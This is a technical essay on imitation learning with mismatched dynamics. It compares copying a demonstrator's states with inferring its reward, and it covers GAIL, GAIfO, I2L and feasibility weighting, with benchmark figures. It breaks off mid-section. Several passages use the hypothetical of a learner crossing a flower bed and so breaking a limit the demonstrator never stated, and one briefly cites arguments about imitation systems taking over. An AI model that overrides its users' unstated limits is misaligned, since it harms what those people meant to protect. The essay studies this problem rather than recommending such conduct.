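# Copying a demonstrator's states or inferring its reward when the learner can act differently

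## The problem of learning from a demonstrator with different abilities

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the learner, learns a task from recordings of another agent, the demonstrator, doing it. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing down a score for doing it well. Most methods assume that the two agents have the same body and act in the same surroundings, but often they do not. For example, a person may show a robot how to pick up a cup, or engineers may train a new robot on recordings from an old one with different joints. The learner can then try to pass through the same situations as the demonstrator, as far as its body allows, or it can try to infer the demonstrator's goal and pursue it in its own way. These two approaches lead to different behavior when the learner has a quicker route that the demonstrator never took.

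### A garden and some definitions

A gardener steers a cart by remote control through a garden three squares wide and three deep, from the bottom left square to a gate in the bottom right. A flower bed fills the two lower squares of the middle column, so the cart goes up two squares, across two and down two, taking six moves. A learner with legs could reach the gate in two moves by walking through the bed. Nobody wrote down why the cart went around it. The cart's wheels may sink in soil, or the gardener may care about the plants.

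The garden example can be described as a Markov decision process, the model behind nearly all the work in this area. A *state* describes the situation at one moment (here, which square the agent is in), and an *action* is what the agent does next, such as "move right". The *dynamics* give the next state, or the odds of each next state, for every state and action. They are usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. If wheels sink in soil, "move right" from the starting square leaves the cart where it was, while the same action puts the legged learner among the flowers. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. A *reward* is a number attached to states, actions or moves, and the agent aims to collect as much of it as possible over time, usually with later rewards discounted at each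 step by a factor γ slightly below one. Some papers use cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed. In imitation learning, the learner is not given the reward.

*Occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each state. The cart visits seven squares once each, counting the start and the gate, so it spends a seventh of its time in each and none in the bed. A learner that crossed would spend a third of its time in the bed. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) of imitation from recordings without actions, gives the discounted formula for a state s as (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), which adds up the probability of being in s at each time t and gives later times less weight. One can also measure occupancy over state-action pairs, or over transitions, which are pairs of a state and the state that follows it. Burnwal and colleagues point out that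 a demonstrator going clockwise round a circle and a learner going anticlockwise have the same occupancy over states. Their occupancies over transitions do not overlap.

*State matching* trains the learner so that its occupancy over states or transitions resembles the demonstrator's, whatever actions this takes. *Reward inference*, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the reward the demonstrator was pursuing and then optimises it under the learner's dynamics. A *shortcut* is a route to the apparent goal that the learner can take but the demonstrations don't include, like the two moves through the bed.

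### Missing abilities and extra abilities

A learner whose dynamics differ from the demonstrator's may be unable to do what the demonstrator did, able to do things the demonstrator could not, or both. For example, a legged robot learning from a wheeled one can cross soil that the wheeled robot cannot, but may not keep up with it on a path.

Most research has focused on learners that lack some of the demonstrator's abilities. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm with seven joints that puts a book on a shelf. In some recordings the arm goes over the books already there, and in others it goes around them. An arm with only three joints can follow the route over the books, but it may hit them if it tries to stay as close as possible to the route around. Cao and colleagues call a transition from s to s′ feasible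 when the learner has at least one action that leads from s to s′ (with certainty if the dynamics are deterministic, with positive probability otherwise). They score each recording by how closely the learner can follow it, and give the ones it cannot follow less weight in training. Any such allowance for transitions the learner cannot make is a *dynamics correction*.

Smaller differences also cause problems. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of a self-driving car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car in the human recordings. They also trained a simulated four-legged walker under half the demonstrator's gravity, and a standard imitation method that worked well under equal gravity failed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) changes the limb lengths and joint ranges of simulated bodies.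 The altered body cannot take up the demonstrator's poses, so the learner cannot start from states the demonstrator reached, which is a common training aid. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) deals with human motions that a robot cannot perform, and estimates from the robot's accumulating experience which parts of a demonstration it can perform.

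*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, by Chen, Monfort and colleagues, studies the reverse of the flower bed example, with a demonstrator that can walk over barriers and a learner that has to go around them. The paper tests this on a nine-by-nine grid with between 20 and 60 obstacles that block only the learner, and scores the learner by its distance from the demonstrator's position at each time step. This score is sensible for a learner that lacks an ability, because the learner has to depart from the demonstration somewhere and the score favors small departures. But it would discourage the legged learner in the garden from crossing the bed, because that learner could get a perfect score by matching the cart's position all the way around and would lose marks as soon as it stepped into the bed.

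Burnwal and colleagues' survey shows how common this focus is. Its discussion of agents with different dynamics starts from the case in which no action available to the learner reproduces the demonstrator's next state. Most of the methods it lists there identify the transitions the learner can make and remove or downweight the rest. These methods don't help in the cart example, because the legged learner can make every move the cart made and a feasibility test would keep the whole recording.

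Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, study learners that can act in ways the demonstrator can't. Their main example is a person who controls a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The recordings show slow, segmented motion, although the arm can move along all its axes at once. On a real arm, a policy trained to copy the recorded actions took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while their method, which rewards progress towards the goal, took 12 seconds. They model the demonstrator as choosing from a set of actions Aᵉ(s) that is a subset of the learner's set A, and assume that it reaches the correct goal and acts optimally within that subset.

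Under that assumption, the cart went round the flower bed because it had to, and the gardener would be glad of the shortcut. The assumption is hard to dispute for a clumsy joystick. It is less obvious for some of the other restrictions Li and colleagues have in mind, since they list safety constraints alongside the limits of the interface. Someone who moves a robot arm slowly because the joystick is slow would welcome a faster robot, but someone who does so because there are people nearby might not.

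A learner that lacks one of the demonstrator's abilities must deviate from the demonstration, and the designer has to choose how. If the learner instead has an extra ability, it could still copy the demonstrator exactly, so the designer has to decide whether it should. That decision depends on what the demonstrator wanted, which is why the dispute centres on extra abilities.

### End, means and limits

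The demonstrator's *intent* consists of the goal it pursued, any preferences it had about how to reach that goal, and any limits it respected. A preference can give way if the alternative saves enough time or effort, but a limit is meant to hold however large the saving. The recorded path round the flower bed is compatible with many combinations of goal, preferences and limits.

| End | Means | Limits | What a learner with legs should do |
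|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the gate | No preference; wheels sink in soil | None | Cross the bed |
| Reach the gate | A smooth surface, to spare the wheels | None | Cross the bed |
| Reach the gate | The route along the border, to look for weeds | None | Go round, unless time is short |
| Reach the gate | No preference | Keep off the plants | Go round |
| Inspect the bed from its open sides; the gate is just where the recording stops | The path beside the bed | None | Go round |

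The smooth-surface case is awkward because the gardener did have a preference about means, but the reason for it was the wheels, so it doesn't apply to a learner without them. A designer who recorded only "prefers paving" would give that learner a rule that no longer served its purpose.

Parts of this division are already in the literature. Burnwal and colleagues describe a family of methods that separates "where to reach" from "how to reach", and they use "intent" only for the where. In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) call imitation between different bodies "under-defined" and ask what a humanoid should do when it imitates a cheetah. It could crawl, which copies the gait, or walk in the same direction, which copies the destination. Both distinctions separate the end from the means, but neither has an obvious place for limits. Limits are the hardest part to see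 in a recording, because a limit that the demonstrator respects shows up only as something that never happens. A limit that the demonstrator respects but never states is an *unspoken constraint*. For example, a demonstrator may stay out of a flower bed because it must keep off the plants or because its wheels sink in soil, and the recording would look the same in either case.

### Why the dispute needs different dynamics

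If the learner were a second cart identical to the first, copying the states and inferring the reward would lead to the same behaviour. If wheels sink in soil, the second cart has to go round. If wheels can cross soil, the first cart could have crossed but didn't, so an observer who assumes the gardener is competent will infer a reward under which going round is best, and the second cart will go round too.

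Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this. The total cost that a policy π can expect is a weighted sum of its occupancy, Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the policy's occupancy over state-action pairs and c(s, a) is the cost of each pair. (They leave out the factor 1 − γ, which changes only the scale.) Write ρᴱ for the demonstrator's occupancy. The gap in cost between the two agents is then

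Σ [ρ(s, a) − ρᴱ(s, a)] c(s, a).

Reward inference, in the form Ho and Ermon study, searches for the cost function that maximizes the gap between the best rival policy's cost and the demonstrator's. The rival's score includes a bonus for randomness, so if two policies have equal cost, the more random one scores better. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a given reward, then finds the best policy under the inferred cost function.

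Inferring a cost function and then optimising it are two halves of one optimisation problem. Each value c(s, a) penalises spending more time in a state-action pair than the demonstrator did, or less. If the cost function may take any values, then for every policy whose occupancy differs from the demonstrator's, some cost function makes the penalty for the difference arbitrarily large. Only a policy with ρ = ρᴱ at every pair avoids this penalty. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two occupancies be equal. Ho and Ermon conclude that the two steps return a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy, whichever cost function the inference step returns. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour (Chen and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), but the ambiguity left after inference is harmless here because every remaining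 candidate leads to the same policy.

In practice a designer has only a finite set of recordings and must constrain the cost function with a penalty called a regulariser. The learner's occupancy then comes close to the demonstrator's without equalling it, and the regulariser determines what counts as close. Ho and Ermon explain that exact matching would be a mistake in a large environment because most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid all of them merely for lack of data. This gives another possible reason why the garden bed is empty in the recordings, since the gardener may sometimes drive across it when nobody is filming.

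Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, extended the result to transitions. They want the learner's actions to have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, even if the actions themselves differ, so their cost depends on the state and the next state, c(s, s′). Inferring such a cost and optimising it gives the same occupancy over transitions as matching that occupancy directly. Two policies can share this occupancy and still take different actions. The equivalence remains a standard starting point. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it for state-action pairs, and Franzmeyer and colleagues restate it for transitions, explicitly requiring that both agents have the same decision process.

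That condition enters the proof through the list of occupancies that are possible at all. An agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else, so every valid occupancy has to satisfy a balance equation at each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) ρ(s′, a),

where p₀ gives the odds of starting in s and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The dynamics P stand in the middle of it. Change P and the set of possible occupancies changes. For the three-jointed arm, some of the demonstrator's transitions drop out of the set, and an exact match may no longer exist. For the legged learner the cart's route is still in the set, and the route through the bed has joined it.

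Ho and Ermon's argument uses the same set of possible occupancies for both steps. If the demonstrator and learner have different sets, the designer has to choose which one to use in the inference step, and the two choices give different results.

One option is to keep comparing the learner with the demonstrator. The learner's own attempts serve as the rival policies, and the reward keeps changing as long as an observer could tell the learner's transitions from the cart's. The legged learner can reproduce those transitions, so successful training ends with it walking round the bed, whatever the gardener wanted. This happened in Li and colleagues' grid experiment. The demonstrator could move in four directions, and it went along the top row and down the right-hand column. The learner could move in eight, so it could have taken a diagonal. Yet it stayed on the demonstrated route under every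 method that Li and colleagues compared with their own, including Ho and Ermon's and Torabi and colleagues'.

One of the methods that did not take the diagonal is called reward inference. It rewards progress, estimated from how long before the goal each demonstrated state came. But its training also pushes this estimate towards zero in the states the learner visits, which makes the diagonal look worthless even though it seems to make faster progress than the detour. Training the reward this way reintroduces the comparison with the demonstrator's states. Li and colleagues' own method took the diagonal because it fills in values for unfamiliar states along the learner's path.

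The other option is to infer the reward first, using the policies available to the demonstrator, and then optimise it under the learner's dynamics. This doesn't push the learner towards the demonstrated states, so its behaviour depends on the reward assigned to places the demonstrator never went. Suppose the inferred reward is 10 for reaching the gate and −1 for each move. Going round earns 4 and crossing the bed earns 8, so the learner crosses. If the reward also includes a penalty for stepping on the plants, the learner goes round when the penalty is above 4 but still crosses when it is below 4. If wheels sink in soil, the cart's six moves are the best it can do whatever the penalty, even if there is none.

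## The case for matching the demonstrator's states

A designer who uses state matching doesn't have to find out why the cart went around the flower bed or put a number on the damage from crossing it. This helps because a recording shows where the demonstrator went far more reliably than it shows what the demonstrator wanted.

### Effects carry over where actions do not

The simplest way to imitate is to copy the recorded actions, but this often fails when the learner has a different body. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, give the example of a slow robot imitating a fast one through a maze. The slow robot can't carry out the fast robot's commands, but the recording still shows the way through. They tested their method, which follows the demonstrator's states, on the Ant, a simulated four-legged body. After they doubled the Ant's density and the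 gearing of its motors, a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions scored 551 on the task, while their method scored 5,608. With the Ant's front legs shortened by a quarter, the scores were 1,042 and 3,306. Copying actions scored slightly higher on an Ant with a tenth of the density (4,937 against 4,335), so recorded actions are sometimes still usable on a changed body.

Gangwani and Peng found that adding the demonstrator's actions to its states can help little. Under altered dynamics, two standard methods that used both states and actions generally did worse than Gangwani and Peng's own method, which used only states.

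With state matching, the designer also doesn't have to choose a reward, which is easy to get wrong. Some earlier methods rewarded the learner for being close to the demonstrator's state at each time step. Torabi and colleagues tried one of these on the task of keeping a double pendulum upright, and it did badly. They suspect this was because it rewarded the learner for matching particular positions at particular moments, when the task only requires the pendulum to stay up.

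Liu and colleagues add that some behaviour cannot be the single best policy under any reward that depends only on the state. Suppose a demonstrator hops back and forth between two states but could also stay in either. If one state has a higher reward, the best policy is to go there and stay. If the rewards are equal, staying is as good as hopping. Liu and colleagues prove that hopping is never the single best policy under the rewards used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a well-known inference method, and point out that walking and running are extended versions of the same loop. A reward on transitions could favour hopping, so this is an argument against a common choice of reward, not against reward inference in general.

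### Limits that nobody listed

A learner that reproduces the cart's occupancy stays off the plants even if nobody told it to avoid them. The *total variation distance* between two occupancies measures how closely the learner matches the demonstrator. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, ½ Σ |ρ(s) − ρᴱ(s)|, so it is 0 when the occupancies are equal and 1 when they share no states. It also equals the largest difference between the shares of time that the two agents spend in any one set of states. A learner at distance d from the demonstrator therefore spends at most a share d of its time in any set of states that the demonstrator never enters, and the designer doesn't have to list these sets.

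However, a small distance limits only how much time the learner spends where the demonstrator didn't go, and a learner can do harm quickly. If one step in a thousand lands among the flowers, it adds only 0.001 to the distance but may still kill a plant. Matching states also protects only against harms that depend on what the state records. A legged learner might be heavier than the cart and crack the paving, and even a perfect match won't prevent that if the state contains only position.

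The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the same attraction in *Against mimicry*, a blog post hosted on Arbital. He considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't try to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a related view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would pose a risk of human extinction and explain why they think each one is wrong. Christiano ultimately rejects the copycat because people and machines have different abilities. His objection is easier to assess after seeing how state matching works and what happens when an exact match is impossible.

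### How adversarial matching works

Torabi and colleagues call their method generative adversarial imitation from observation, or GAIfO. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the learner's policy. The other, the *discriminator*, takes a transition from s to s′ and outputs a number D(s, s′) between 0 and 1. Both networks start with random settings, and training repeats these steps:

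1. The learner acts in its own environment, and the program stores the resulting transitions.
2. The discriminator trains on these transitions and the demonstrator's. Training pushes its output towards 1 for the learner's transitions and towards 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning with the reward −log D(s, s′), which is large where D is small. The learner therefore shifts towards transitions that resemble the demonstrator's.

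For any fixed policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, s′) = ρ(s, s′) / [ρ(s, s′) + ρᴱ(s, s′)],

where ρ and ρᴱ are the two agents' occupancies over transitions. If the demonstrator makes a transition four times as often as the learner does, D is 0.2 and the reward is 1.6 (using natural logarithms). As the learner makes that transition more often, D rises towards ½ and the reward falls towards 0.69. When the occupancies agree, D is ½ everywhere and no transition pays better than any other.

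This reward measures only how the two agents currently differ. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, makes the same point about a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, which also trains a classifier against the learner. Abbeel and Ng called the classifier a reward function but stressed that it need not match the demonstrator's actual reward.

When the learner and demonstrator had the same body, GAIfO performed about as well as Ho and Ermon's method on simulated balancing and walking tasks, even though that method also used the demonstrator's actions.

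### When the demonstrator's transitions are impossible

If the learner cannot make any of the demonstrator's transitions, ρᴱ is zero for every transition the learner makes. The best discriminator then outputs 1 for all of them, so the reward is always −log 1 = 0. Transitions close to the demonstrator's get the same reward as distant ones, so the reward doesn't indicate how to improve the policy.

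*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives the example of a demonstrator that crosses a grid along its diagonal and a learner that can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every square on the demonstrator's path by stepping through one extra square each time, but it can't reproduce any of the demonstrator's moves. A discriminator with enough capacity could tell the two agents apart perfectly.

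Real discriminators don't always reach that point, and the effect on performance varies widely. Gangwani and Peng ran GAIfO on the Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner. GAIfO scored 5,082 when the learner and demonstrator had the same dynamics, 1,518 when the learner had half the gravity, and −234 when the learner's body was twice as dense. On the Ant, it scored 3,667 with doubled density, slightly more than the 3,452 it scored with no change.

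### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

In Gangwani and Peng's method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), the learner imitates those of its own attempts that most resemble the demonstrator's behavior. All of these attempts are possible for the learner because it produced them itself.

I2L uses the *Wasserstein distance* to pick them out. This treats each occupancy as a pile of earth and measures the least work, in weight times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. Unlike the total variation distance, it accounts for how far apart states are, so a path one square to the side of the demonstrator's counts as close. A network called the critic estimates the distance. Training raises the critic's output on the demonstrator's states and lowers it on the states in a store of five of the learner's attempts, while limiting how steeply the output can change. Each new attempt's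 score is the critic's average output over its states. A new attempt replaces the lowest-scoring one in the store if its own score is higher.

The learner then imitates the store using AIRL. This is possible because the store contains the learner's own actions, which AIRL needs and the demonstrations lack. Gangwani and Peng justify the extra step with an inequality. For a function f that AIRL learns as its reward,

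E_ρᴱ[f] ≥ E_ρ̃[f] − L · W(ρᴱ, ρ̃),

where ρ̃ is the occupancy of the store, W is the Wasserstein distance and L is a bound on how steeply f changes. The left side is part of what one would like to maximise but can't compute without the demonstrator's actions. Raising the right side raises a floor under it.

They tested I2L on four simulated bodies, with a single recording of 1,000 states for each, and changed the learner's gravity, density or joint friction. The scores use each task's built-in reward, which the learner never sees, and the I2L experiments average eight runs. Halving the gravity gave these results:

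| Body | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant (four legs) | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

For the other two changes, Gangwani and Peng highlight I2L's scores against those of a baseline that matches single states. On a Half-Cheetah with twice the density, I2L scored 3,975 and the baseline 923. On a Hopper with three times the joint friction, I2L scored 2,084 and the baseline 810. The size of the store made little difference in the half-gravity Half-Cheetah task, where a store of one attempt worked well and a store of 50 did little harm.

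I2L clearly helps, but it doesn't restore the performance lost when the dynamics change. The Ant's score fell by half under low gravity, and the demonstrator's recording had scored 4,800.

### Aiming for the nearest reachable state

I2L relies on the learner producing good attempts by chance. Gangwani and colleagues' later method instead trains an extra policy, the *advisor*, in the learner's environment. At each state in the recording, the advisor should choose an action that leads as close as possible to the demonstrator's next state.

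They first define closeness as the log-probability of the advisor's transition under the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator could never have made that transition, the log-probability is minus infinity, which is useless for training. They replace it with a score from a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on the demonstrator's transitions. The score is close to 1 when the two networks' outputs match, as they do on transitions like the demonstrator's, and falls smoothly towards 0 as the outputs diverge on other transitions.

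The learner then matches the advisor's state-action pairs. The advisor performs poorly on its own because it looks only one step ahead and wasn't trained on states outside the recording. On a Half-Cheetah with twice the mass, the advisor earned 19% of the demonstrator's score and the learner earned 57%. With doubled joint friction, the advisor earned 27% and the learner 82%.

Gangwani and colleagues tested five bodies under three separate changes: twice the mass, half the gravity and twice the joint friction. They report that their method learned noticeably more efficiently in eight of the fifteen combinations and did about as well as the best alternative in the others. No method made much progress with low gravity on the Ant or doubled mass on a humanoid. One alternative, which matched single states instead of transitions, often did better than GAIfO. This fits the diagonal example, in which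 the learner can visit all of the demonstrator's states but make none of its moves.

Liu and colleagues had also chosen to match single states, because this weaker requirement leaves more room for differences between bodies. But it can be too weak. They consider a demonstrator that runs 100 laps of a circuit while the learner completes ten. Both spend about the same share of their time at each point, so their state occupancies nearly match.

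State alignment adds a local target. One model, trained on the recordings, predicts the demonstrator's next state from the current one, and a second predicts which of the learner's actions would lead there. The learner stays close to that action and is also rewarded for keeping the overall distribution of states it visits close to the demonstrator's, as measured by Wasserstein distance. If the learner drifts slightly off the path, the local prediction tends to bring it back. If it strays too far for that prediction to be reliable, it relies on the reward for matching the overall distribution instead.

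"State Alignment-based Imitation Learning" describes its method as leading in all six altered-body tests, but its own figures show two exceptions. Copying actions did better on the light Ant, and AIRL scored 301 to state alignment's 286 on a swimming body with 2.5 times the density. In the paper's most striking result, an Ant learned to cross a maze from recordings of a single moving point, succeeding 80% of the time after a million training steps. That experiment matched only position, so it is partly a case of matching selected features.

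### Giving impossible recordings less weight

The feasibility weighting of Cao and colleagues keeps the matching method and changes the data. Cao and Sadigh describe one such weight in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*. They train a model on random behaviour in the learner's simulator to predict which action leads from one state to another. Starting from a recording's first state, the model repeatedly picks an action aimed at the recording's next state, and the simulator computes where the learner ends up. The weight depends on the average distance between the recorded states and the states the learner reaches. It is 1 if the distance is below a lower threshold, 0 if it is above an upper one, and in between otherwise. The lower threshold allows for small prediction errors, which would accumulate even on a path the learner could follow.

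Building that model means exploring the learner's abilities in advance. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* introduces EF-GAIfO, which avoids this by estimating feasibility during training. A network learns to compress and reconstruct the transitions the robot has made so far. If it reconstructs a demonstrated transition badly, the robot has probably never done anything similar, and that transition gets less weight when the discriminator trains. The weight on each demonstrated transition changes as the robot gains experience. In a test where a moving point had a speed limit and half the recordings broke it, the average weight rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end for recordings within the speed limit, and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the rest.

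In that test, the point reached its goal 90% of the time with EF-GAIfO and 15% with plain GAIfO. When the recordings mixed two routes the point could follow with three it couldn't, it reached the goal 100% and 50% of the time, respectively. The researchers then trained a four-legged robot to walk to an object and pick it up, using human recordings that included fast reaches and steep tilts. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials with EF-GAIfO and 35% to 42% with plain GAIfO, depending on where the object was. On the real robot, the rates were 70% to 80% with EF-GAIfO and 10% to 20% with plain GAIfO. There were only ten real trials for each of the four placements, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

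These 2026 results are good evidence that correcting for dynamics helps when the learner can't reproduce some demonstrations. But the corrections depend on the two agents having comparable states. For instance, *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the agents differ in actions and dynamics but assumes they share a state space.

### What the corrections do for a more capable learner

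All four methods lead a legged learner round the bed, because the cart's recording contains nothing for them to correct. Feasibility weighting keeps the whole recording. The advisor picks the action that leads to the cart's next square, and state alignment sets that square as the local target. The critic in I2L scores a walk round the bed, which matches the cart's states exactly, higher than one that crosses it.

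With these corrections, the learner doesn't have to match transitions it can't make, but it still can't replace the demonstrator's transitions with better ones. A feasibility weight measures only whether the learner can do what the demonstrator did, not whether the demonstrator would have preferred something else.

Weighting can lead to a better route if somebody has already demonstrated it. Cao and Sadigh describe three cars that have to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. One can turn freely, one can make only right-angle turns, and one can't turn at all. Each has a different best path under the same reward, and the freely turning car's path is the best of the three. A learner that can turn freely would benefit from copying that path, and Cao and Sadigh add an optimality score that favours demonstrations with higher returns from the same starting point. But someone has to supply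 the return of each demonstration, which gives up part of the original appeal that nobody had to define good performance.

State matching also protects unspoken constraints best for the more capable learner, the case in which it wastes the most ability. A learner that can match the demonstrator exactly never has to enter a state the demonstrator avoided, but a less capable one may have to. In the diagonal example, the less capable learner has to pass through squares the demonstrator never visited, and the advisor chooses between them by their distance from the demonstrator's next square. If one of two equally close squares were a flower bed, this rule would not steer the learner away from it.

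### Ten steps in the garden

How strongly matching discourages the shortcut depends partly on what happens after an agent reaches the gate. Suppose each run lasts ten time steps and an agent that reaches the gate waits there. The cart spends one step at the start, one on each of the five squares along its path, and four at the gate. A learner that crosses the bed spends one step at the start, one in the bed, and eight at the gate.

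| Learner's behaviour | Start | Five path squares, total | Bed | Gate | Distance from cart, by square | Distance from cart, at the gate or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cart's route at its speed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the bed at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Waits four extra steps, then crosses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows the cart's route at double speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

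The total variation distance for the immediate shortcut is half of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.5. Given equal numbers of squares from both agents, the best possible discriminator could then tell which agent a square came from 75% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the learner missing the path and reaching the gate early, since it spends only a tenth of its time in the flower bed.

Early arrival counts against the learner even if the designer compares only whether an agent is at the gate. The cart is there 0.4 of the time and the learner 0.8, so the distance is still 0.4. The learner could reduce it to zero by waiting four extra steps at the start and then walking through the bed. This comparison would leave the plants unprotected and reward the learner for wasting time.

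A learner that stays off the bed is also penalized for being faster than the cart. If it follows the cart's route two squares at a time, it reaches the gate in three moves and its distance from the cart is 0.3, though the gardener would be unlikely to object. Ending each run at the gate removes the waiting but raises the distance for the shortcut across the bed to 0.71, because the cart then spends five sevenths of its time on the five path squares and the learner spends none there.

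Comparing transitions, as GAIfO does, is also stricter. Ten steps contain nine transitions, and the cart shares only three of them with the immediate shortcut, the ones it spends waiting at the gate, so the distance is two thirds.

A designer might want to keep the timing, for example if other machines in the garden depend on it. But timing often results from the demonstrator's abilities, as with the robot arm that moved slowly because of its joystick. State matching preserves these effects along with any limits the demonstrator intended, and the occupancies alone don't show which were intended.

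### Christiano's objection

Arbital's post gives an example where mimicry leads to a worse problem than slowness. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Christiano points out that on many natural measures, the robot mimics the person best by failing every time, because failing is the only thing both of them do. The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does.

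He is right about the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that GAIfO minimises, which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no overlap. If fast success, slow success and failure count as three separate outcomes, a robot that always stacks slowly scores 1. One that fails 5% of the time, like the person, and otherwise stacks slowly scores 0.95, and one that always fails scores 0.86. The total variation distance doesn't reward failing more often than the person, but it doesn't penalise it either, since it is 0.95 for every failure rate from 5% upwards.

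The result depends on treating slow success as completely different from fast success, but the blocks' positions are much alike in both. The blocks pass through the same places and, if each recording ends when the stack is finished, spend roughly the same share of the time in each. A Wasserstein distance over positions would therefore favour slow stacking over a collapsed pile. State alignment and I2L both use that distance, which partly addresses the example. The example is a bigger problem for matching transitions, because the slow robot's blocks move less between one moment and the next.

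Christiano's general point still holds. When an exact match is impossible, the outcome depends on how the system approximates a goal it can't reach, and there is no longer a guarantee that it will never do anything its user wouldn't do. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising either an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He would still like to repair direct imitation, though, because maximisation has its own problems.

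A supporter of state matching can reply that the objection applies to learners that can't match the demonstrator's states, and the legged learner can. The promise still holds for its position. The cart's path is the only route the gardener is known to have accepted, and taking any other means guessing that the gardener would accept it too. A wrong guess would destroy the plants, while following the path takes four extra moves.

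I find this reply convincing as a defence of the path and weaker as a defence of the recording.

The recordings in the block example include collapsed piles, which the person did not accept. Someone has to remove these before training, which requires judging what the task was for. Accepting one route also doesn't mean refusing the others, since a gardener with a cart may never have considered going through the bed.

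Christiano suggests a remedy for a related problem, in which the user can't do the task well enough to demonstrate it. The user could produce the demonstrations with help from another AI system, such as one that handles basic motions. In the garden example, the gardener would steer a machine with legs. If the gardener still steered it round the bed, the learner would have a much better reason to go round too. If the gardener steered it through the bed, state matching would copy the shortcut.

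## The case for inferring the demonstrator's reward

A person on foot who watches a wheelchair user take the long ramp to a library door will usually climb the steps, because the ramp is the best way in only for someone who needs it. Reward inference applies this reasoning to machines. A demonstrator's path depends on both its goal and its abilities, so a learner with different abilities should adopt the goal and work out its own path.

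Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards as portable and as the most basic and complete account of an agent's intentions. Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, expect an inferred reward to transfer to new dynamics because an agent can optimise it again under them. In the garden, the reward of 10 for reaching the gate and −1 for each move suits both the cart and a learner with legs.

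Reward inference also avoids some awkward results of state matching. A learner that follows the cart's path at double speed earns 7 instead of 4 under this reward, but state matching penalises it for being early. In Christiano's slow-robot example, a robot rewarded for a finished stack of blocks scores higher by finishing slowly than by ending with a collapsed pile.

An inferred reward can make the learner respect a limit even where the demonstrator never had to. Suppose the gardener later plants flowers across the cart's old path. A learner that matches positions will walk through them, but one whose inferred reward penalizes stepping on plants, wherever they grow, will look for a way around. This only works if the inferred penalty applies to plants rather than to two particular squares.

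### Maximum-entropy reward inference

Inferring a reward is difficult because several policies may be equally good under one reward, and many rewards may make the same policy best. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, from 2008, deals with the first problem by assuming that the demonstrator acts partly at random but favours actions that lead to more reward. Its policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)))],

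where H is entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect after taking a in s, including later bonuses for randomness.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and trajectories the demonstrator cannot make have probability zero. For example, if there are two routes to a goal, with total rewards of −2 and −3, the demonstrator takes the better one e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) of the time, or 73%.

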